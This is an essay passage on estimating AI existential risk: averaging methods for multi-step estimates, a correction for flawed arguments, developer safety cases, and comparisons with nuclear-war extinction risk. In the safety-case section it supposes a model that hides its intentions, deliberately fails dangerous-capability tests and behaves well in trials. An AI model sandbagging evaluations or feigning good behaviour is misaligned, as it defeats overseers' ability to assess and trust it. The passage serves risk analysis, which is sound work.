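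Bates thought this hid how much people disagreed, so the essay uses a simulation that picks one person's answer at random for each step and multiplies the six answers. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the products were below 3 percent and about 5 percent were above 50 percent. Their geometric mean was 1.6 percent, which became the essay's headline estimate.

A low estimate for one step has a large effect because later steps cannot raise the product. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the product unchanged.

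But disagreement does not by itself lower the average risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half of people put the chance at 10 percent and half at 90 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. If we draw one estimate at random for each step and multiply them, the four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. These also average 25 percent, but their geometric mean is 9 percent.

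When the draws are independent, the average product equals the product of the averages, apart from chance variation. Bates accepts that the simple average of the simulated products is much higher than 1.6 percent, perhaps around 15 percent. The drop to 1.6 percent therefore comes from using the geometric mean. If each product is the probability of catastrophe in a world we might be living in, the overall probability is the simple average, as with the eggs from two farms.

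Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations. They wanted to know how likely it is that there are none, which can't be worked out from the average number of civilisations alone. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but the chance of there being none would be 50 percent. If a coin toss instead decided whether AI catastrophe was certain or impossible, its overall probability would be 50 percent, the average of 100 percent and zero.

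The random draws also split up each person's answers, which may be correlated. In the two-step example, the people who say 10 percent for the first step might also say 10 percent for the second. Half of the group would then get a product of 1 percent and the other half 81 percent, so the average would be 41 percent instead of 25. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When the 42 people estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2 percent, somewhat above the product of 18.7 percent.

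A different objection, from a reader of the essay, was that Bates varies the probabilities but keeps the model's structure fixed, so that a catastrophe always requires all six steps. The reader expected a wider range of models to give a much higher risk. Bates agreed that some of the essay's claims were too strong and applied only to this kind of catastrophe, but thought other structures could also lower the figure, for instance if they made deliberate misuse more likely than loss of control. Bates also merged some of the steps as a check, which hardly changed the geometric mean. This tests whether the model includes unnecessary steps, but can't show whether it leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

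A reader who sees a 20 percent chance that the structure is wrong, and sets r at 10 percent, would raise the 1.6 percent estimate to 3.3 percent and lower the 18.7 percent estimate to 17 percent. The correction therefore changes the estimate far less than the choice between the two means does.

The simulation is more useful for finding which questions matter most. Answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI accounted for much of the difference between the low-risk and high-risk results. The self-described experts gave 75.9 percent for AI disempowering humanity, compared with 57 percent for the whole group. Better evidence on that step could therefore change the estimate considerably.

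### When one model sets the average

A reader can also allow for different model structures by giving weight to several models. In an example from an online discussion of such estimates, Harriet is undecided between three simplified views of AI. She gives 5 percent to the view that AI rapidly improves itself and catastrophe is almost certain. She gives 70 percent to a cautiously optimistic view that progress is slow, warnings come early and the risk is 1 percent. She gives the remaining 25 percent to a sceptical view that AI is mostly hype and the risk is one in a trillion.

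Harriet's overall probability is 5.7 percent, and 5 percentage points of that come from the view she finds least likely. If she lowered that view's weight to 1 percent and kept the ratio between the other two views' weights the same, the total would fall to 1.7 percent. She would therefore learn most from evidence about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, even though she thinks it probably couldn't.

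The discussion also includes a warning about this kind of average. A cosmologist who has no idea how likely a strange catastrophe is spreads his belief evenly over 100 ranges between one in 10¹⁰⁰ and 1, each covering a factor of ten. His average is 0.43 percent, about one in 230, and nine tenths of it comes from the top range. If he had started at one in 10¹⁰ instead, the average would have been 4.3 percent. His answer therefore depends on an arbitrary lowest value. A value for r obtained in the same way would have the same problem, so Harriet needs reasons for the 5 percent weight.

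*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses weights to combine Carlsmith's premises with broader considerations, such as what happened when earlier technologies transformed society. If the premises imply 5 percent, the broader considerations imply 20 percent, and a user gives the premises three times as much weight, the weighted average is 8.75 percent. This is the same calculation as the formula with q at 25 percent and r at 20 percent.

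### Flat denials

In the survey of AI researchers that Kauk used, at least about one respondent in twenty put the risk at zero or very close to it. If such an answer rests on an argument, a q of 20 percent and an r of 1 percent raise it to 0.2 percent, the same result as for an estimate of one in a million.

A very low answer may only be shorthand for "very unlikely". Good Judgment's original data listed one superforecaster's answer to several questions as 0.01 percent. Carlsmith read the review behind those answers and changed some of them to "less than .5%" or "well below .5%". The 0.5 percent limit is 50 times the original figure. Bates treated every 0 percent in the survey as 1 percent, assuming that people meant "almost certainly not". Otherwise a single zero could have made the geometric mean zero.

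To get one in a million from Carlsmith's premises, a sceptic would have to give them an average probability of 10 percent. A sceptic who rejected only one premise and accepted the others would need to be almost certain that it was false. For example, an argument that current methods will never produce AI that can plan as well as a person may be a good reason to doubt the first premise, but it doesn't rule out new methods before 2070. The superforecasters, who gave a very low overall risk, put the chance that the first premise is true at 80 percent.

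According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, other sceptics often say they can find no particular mistake in an argument for AI catastrophe, but distrust it because it is abstract, has many steps and belongs to a class of arguments that often fail. The superforecasters' low estimates may partly reflect this general doubt, which is a sensible reason for a high q.

However, distrust of an argument for catastrophe moves the estimate toward r, not toward zero. If a reader is 90 percent sure that an argument implying a 99 percent chance of catastrophe is flawed, and puts r at 1 percent, her overall probability is 10.8 percent. To get below one in a thousand, she would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the argument was flawed and also believe that r was below one in a thousand. She would need separate support for that second belief, and an argument that future AI will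 be harmless is often as abstract as an argument that it will not be.

### Developers' safety arguments

A developer can also give a low estimate for its own AI model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that many organisations rate risks in words or on a scale rather than with a probability. If a developer calls the risk from a new model "very low", a reader cannot apply the formula without knowing what the words mean. They could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and they might cover only a single kind of accident, the period before the next model, or one way of using the system.

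The evidence behind a rating may also measure something other than the probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues found that published risk estimates for advanced AI mostly measure what a model can do, such as how well it performs on a test. Risk also depends on who uses the model, what they try to do with it and who tries to stop them. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe. It isn't meant to estimate how likely harm is or to list every way harm could happen, so even a sound safety case can leave out the route by which a disaster occurs.

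Touzet and colleagues compared AI with five other fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine strict guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability. Guarantees are harder to give for AI, because developers train a model on data instead of designing each of its parts. A model's good behaviour in a laboratory is also unlikely to show for certain how it will behave elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should model complete paths to harm, independent experts should check these risk models, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance.

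Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot cause a catastrophe because the model failed every test of dangerous skills. If the argument is sound, the risk is about zero. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the tests missed something important, and a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe if they did, the overall risk is one in two million. The developer might run the same tests on a later model and again rate the risk as about zero. If the later model could do far more harm when the tests are wrong, the chance of catastrophe in that case might be one in 1,000. The overall risk would then be one in 20,000, a hundred times as high, even though the rating and the quality of the tests had not changed.

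As with the accelerators, a second argument helps less if it shares a weakness with the first. The developer might add that the model behaved well in every trial, so it would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. But a model that hides its intentions could fail the skill tests on purpose and also behave well in the trials.

Even a correct rating for one model covers only a small part of the risk Carlsmith estimated. His premises cover every such system that anyone builds before 2070, including those from developers who publish no safety case. If developers release twenty models, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2 percent.

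## How does it change the comparison between AI and nuclear war?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a century at about one in ten, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists both figures as chances of human extinction, which is a narrower event. Estimates can also cover different periods. Grilo's figure for nuclear war, one in 169 billion, is for a single year. Comparing it with Ord's one in ten for AI would make AI seem about 17 billion times as dangerous, but a factor of a hundred in that ratio comes from comparing a century with a year.

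A fair comparison needs the same event and the same period for both risks. Grilo estimates the chance of extinction from nuclear war over a century at 5.93 in ten billion. For AI, 90 percent can represent very high estimates such as Soares's, though his figures are for existential catastrophe rather than extinction. The AI figure is then about 1.5 billion times the nuclear one.

### The gap after the correction

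Suppose a reader gives the argument about AI a 30 percent chance of a flaw (q), and puts the chance that AI causes extinction if the argument fails (r) at 2 percent. For Grilo's argument about nuclear war, she sets q at 10 percent and r at 0.1 percent. These values are only for illustration. The overall probabilities are

AI: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 2% = 63.6%

Nuclear war: 0.9 × 0.0000000593% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.01%.

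Accounting for possible flaws in the arguments, AI is estimated to be about 6,400 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, down from 1.5 billion times. Nearly all of the change comes from the nuclear estimate, which rose by a factor of about 170,000, while the AI estimate fell by less than a third.

How much the gap narrows depends on r for nuclear war. A value of 0.1 percent is high, equal to Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. If we use Oman's guess that a war causing a global food shortage would have a 0.001 to 0.01 percent chance of leading to extinction, AI would still be 1.1 million to 11 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The original ratio is too large in each case, but we can't determine from these examples which ratio should replace it.

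AI remains the greater risk for almost any values of q and r a reader might choose. If r for AI is 2 percent, the overall probability for AI is between 2 and 90 percent, whatever the value of q. Nuclear war could then be the greater risk only if its own flaw term, qr, was above 2 percent, which would require an r above 4 percent if q was 50 percent. If r for AI was practically zero, the reader would have to be about 99.99 percent sure that the AI argument was flawed before the overall probability for AI fell to 0.01 percent.

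### Two very low figures

The comparison changes if the stated figure for AI is also very low. Suppose someone argues that the chance of extinction by AI this century is one in ten million, and a reader sets q at 20 percent and r at 2 percent. The overall probability is 0.4 percent, which is 40 times the 0.01 percent for nuclear war.

Before the correction, the AI figure was about 170 times the nuclear one, but this ratio has almost no influence on the result. When a stated probability is far below qr, the overall probability is practically equal to qr, so

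AI risk ÷ nuclear risk ≈ (qr for AI) ÷ (qr for nuclear war).

If we swapped the two stated figures, giving nuclear war one in ten million and AI 5.93 in ten billion, the overall probabilities would still be about 0.4 and 0.01 percent. The table keeps the original figures and varies only q and r.

| AI: q and r | Nuclear war: q and r | AI overall | Nuclear war overall | More likely to cause extinction |
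|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 2% | 10%, 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.01% | AI, 40 times |
| 20%, 0.1% | 10%, 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% | AI, 2 times |
| 20%, 0.05% | 10%, 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | Equal |
| 20%, 0.05% | 50%, 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | Nuclear war, 5 times |
| 1%, 2% | 50%, 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.05% | Nuclear war, 2.5 times |
| 20%, 2% | 50%, 1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | Nuclear war, 1.25 times |

In the fifth row, r is still 20 times as high for AI as for nuclear war. The estimated chance of catastrophe is nevertheless higher for nuclear war, because the reader trusts the argument that AI is safe far more than she trusts Grilo's argument.

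In the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, the order of the two risks also reverses at the low end. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the forecasts to yearly rates and left out answers of exactly zero. The median risk of extinction was 0.0129 percent a year for AI and 0.00128 percent for nuclear war, a ratio of about ten. But at the 5th percentile, which only one answer in twenty fell below, the risk from nuclear war was about seven times the risk from AI. The reversal reflects how much more the forecasters disagreed about AI. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th for AI and 5,760 times for nuclear war. The two low figures may come from different people, so they don't show that any particular forecaster ranked nuclear war higher.

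### Grilo's own comparison

No published comparison appears to apply the correction to both risks. In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) compared several dangers using Metaculus forecasts and guesses. His estimate of AI's importance relative to the others was similar to Ord's. His later essay, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, is the closest to a comparison that corrects both risks. It puts the risk of extinction by AI at 0.001 percent a year between 2025 and 2050, which is 1.69 million times his figure for nuclear war.

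Grilo based the AI figure on how species die out. One common cause is the arrival of a new species that the old one has had no chance to adapt to, and he thinks advanced AI could be like a new species. He started with one in a million, the same number he had used for famine after a nuclear war, but treated it as a yearly risk. He then raised it tenfold for reasons specific to AI.

His ratio of 1.69 million is therefore the product of three factors:

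- 10, because he raised the starting figure for AI
- about 1,800, because a nuclear war first has to happen and cause a food shortage
- 93, because he averaged the nuclear figure with his estimate from past wars and did not do this for AI.

The last factor comes from a choice of method. Grilo thought past wars were good evidence against extinction through an AI war, but he saw a greater danger in natural selection favouring AI over humans. Without the averaging, his ratio would be about 18,000.

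Over a century, his AI figure is about 0.1 percent. With q at 20 percent and r at 2 percent, it becomes 0.48 percent, or 48 times the 0.01 percent for nuclear war. The AI figure is a personal guess that may already allow for error. Correcting only the nuclear figure gives a ratio of about ten.

Grilo accepted that unknown dangers affect both risks, but said it was unclear whether they made him underestimate nuclear war relative to AI. With these values of q and r, they did make him underestimate it. If the nuclear risk is 0.01 percent, the AI risk would have to be far above 100 percent to stay 1.69 million times as large, which is impossible. Even with the low end of Oman's range, the AI risk would have to be about 9 percent, roughly 90 times Grilo's own figure.

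The size of the ratio matters because Grilo used it to advise donors. He estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk and $114 million on reducing risk from advanced AI, so the extinction risk per dollar spent was about 60 million times higher for AI. He thought no nuclear project could overcome that difference. With a ratio of 48, the risk per dollar would be about 1,700 times higher. This still favours funding AI risk reduction, but an unusually effective nuclear project could make up more of the difference. However, almost all of the corrected nuclear risk comes from dangers that Grilo's model may have missed, and he points out that such dangers are harder to reduce because we know less about them.

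### Does the correction favour one risk?

The historical record helps us judge how often nuclear war might happen, but not how often it would cause extinction. We can still use the chance of war to check a guess about extinction. In the earlier example with two models, the chance of war between nuclear powers over the next century was 27 percent. If r is 0.1 percent, about one such war in 270 would have to kill everyone, and we can compare that with what scientists know about soot, harvests and food stocks. For AI, r is much harder to check because nobody can yet divide it into a measured rate and a physical effect.

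Arguments about AI also depend on more untested premises. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses claims about objective morality that could undermine the case for AI risk if true. Häggström is sceptical of these claims but thinks they deserve some probability, so they lower the risk without bringing it to zero. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at around 10 percent, close to Ord's figure. An estimate of famine after a nuclear war doesn't require any view about objective morality.

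These are reasons to set q higher for AI, which can lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on the stated risk. In the examples above, doubling q from 30 to 60 percent would lower the estimate from 63.6 to 37.2 percent when the stated risk is 90 percent. Doubling q from 20 to 40 percent would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8 percent when the stated risk is one in ten million.

The adjustment can raise or lower the estimate for nuclear war too. In response to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Clare wrote that his estimate of about 1 percent this century should have allowed for more model uncertainty. With q at 50 percent and r at 0.1 percent, his estimate falls to 0.55 percent, which is still above the 0.4 percent for AI in the example with a very low stated figure. Someone who starts with Clare's estimate could rank nuclear war above AI, while someone who starts with Grilo's would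 rank it far below, even if they agree about AI.

### Doubts that affect both risks

Some doubts apply to both AI and nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause extinction, any catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time. A reader who decides humanity is less resilient than she thought should therefore raise r for both risks.

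If both stated estimates are very low, doubling both values of r doubles both corrected estimates, and AI remains 40 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But if the stated estimate for AI is 90 percent, the corrected AI estimate rises only from 63.6 to 64.2 percent while the nuclear estimate doubles, so the ratio falls from about 6,400 to 3,200. Doubling both values of r leaves the ratio unchanged only when both corrected estimates come almost entirely from the flaw term.

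Resilience may matter more for nuclear war than for AI. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected people to survive a nuclear war in places such as New Zealand and the highlands of Papua New Guinea, and one noted that even Antarctica has about 5,000 people in summer. Distance and local food would help in a famine, but they would help less against a hostile AI that could reach every continent. Evidence that isolated communities could feed themselves would therefore lower r more for nuclear war than for AI.

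The risks also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) warns that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could become military and make a nuclear first strike more likely. Some of the tournament's forecasters included wars caused by AI in their nuclear estimates. If such a war is included in both the AI and nuclear estimates, adding them counts it twice. If it is included in only one, the choice of which one could determine which risk ranks higher when both are small.

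There is a smaller connection in the other direction, because humanity can go extinct only once. If AI has a 64 percent chance of killing everyone this century, it may do so before a nuclear war could. This could reduce the estimated chance of extinction from nuclear war by at most about two thirds, which is little compared with a ratio of 6,400.

### Extinction or existential catastrophe

If we compare existential catastrophes instead of extinctions, r rises for both risks, but not necessarily by the same factor. The critic of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* who feared a permanent dictatorship after a nuclear war also argued that extinction makes up a much larger share of existential risk for AI than for nuclear war. Grilo replied that he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to such a regime this century was below one in 100 million.

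Grilo also replied that much of the existential risk from AI comes from outcomes other than extinction. He cited Metaculus forecasts in which an "AI dystopia" was about five times as likely by 2050 as a "paperclipalypse", in which AI wipes out humanity. If the dystopia were permanent, the total existential risk from AI would be about six times the risk of extinction alone.

Suppose changing the event raises r sixfold for AI, from 2 to 12 percent, and tenfold for nuclear war, from 0.1 to 1 percent. If both stated figures are very low and q stays at 20 percent for AI and 10 percent for nuclear war, the overall probabilities are 2.4 and 0.1 percent. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk falls from 40 to 24. But Grilo's argument is mainly about war deaths and starvation, so it supports a low risk of dictatorship much less strongly. A reader might therefore raise q for nuclear war to 50 percent,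 which would bring the ratio below 5.

A still longer view can have the opposite effect and raise the ratio. Grilo, writing about asteroids, estimated a 0.05 percent chance that no species as capable as humans would evolve after human extinction while the Earth remained habitable. He thinks extinction by AI would be harder to recover from, because AI would keep control of the future. If we counted only a permanent loss of intelligent life on Earth and applied his asteroid estimate to nuclear war, the nuclear extinction risk would fall by a factor of about 2,000 and the ratio would rise from 40 to about 80,000. However, Grilo derived the 0.05 percent from the 66 million years since the last mass extinction, and a single interval is weak evidence about how often intelligent life evolves.
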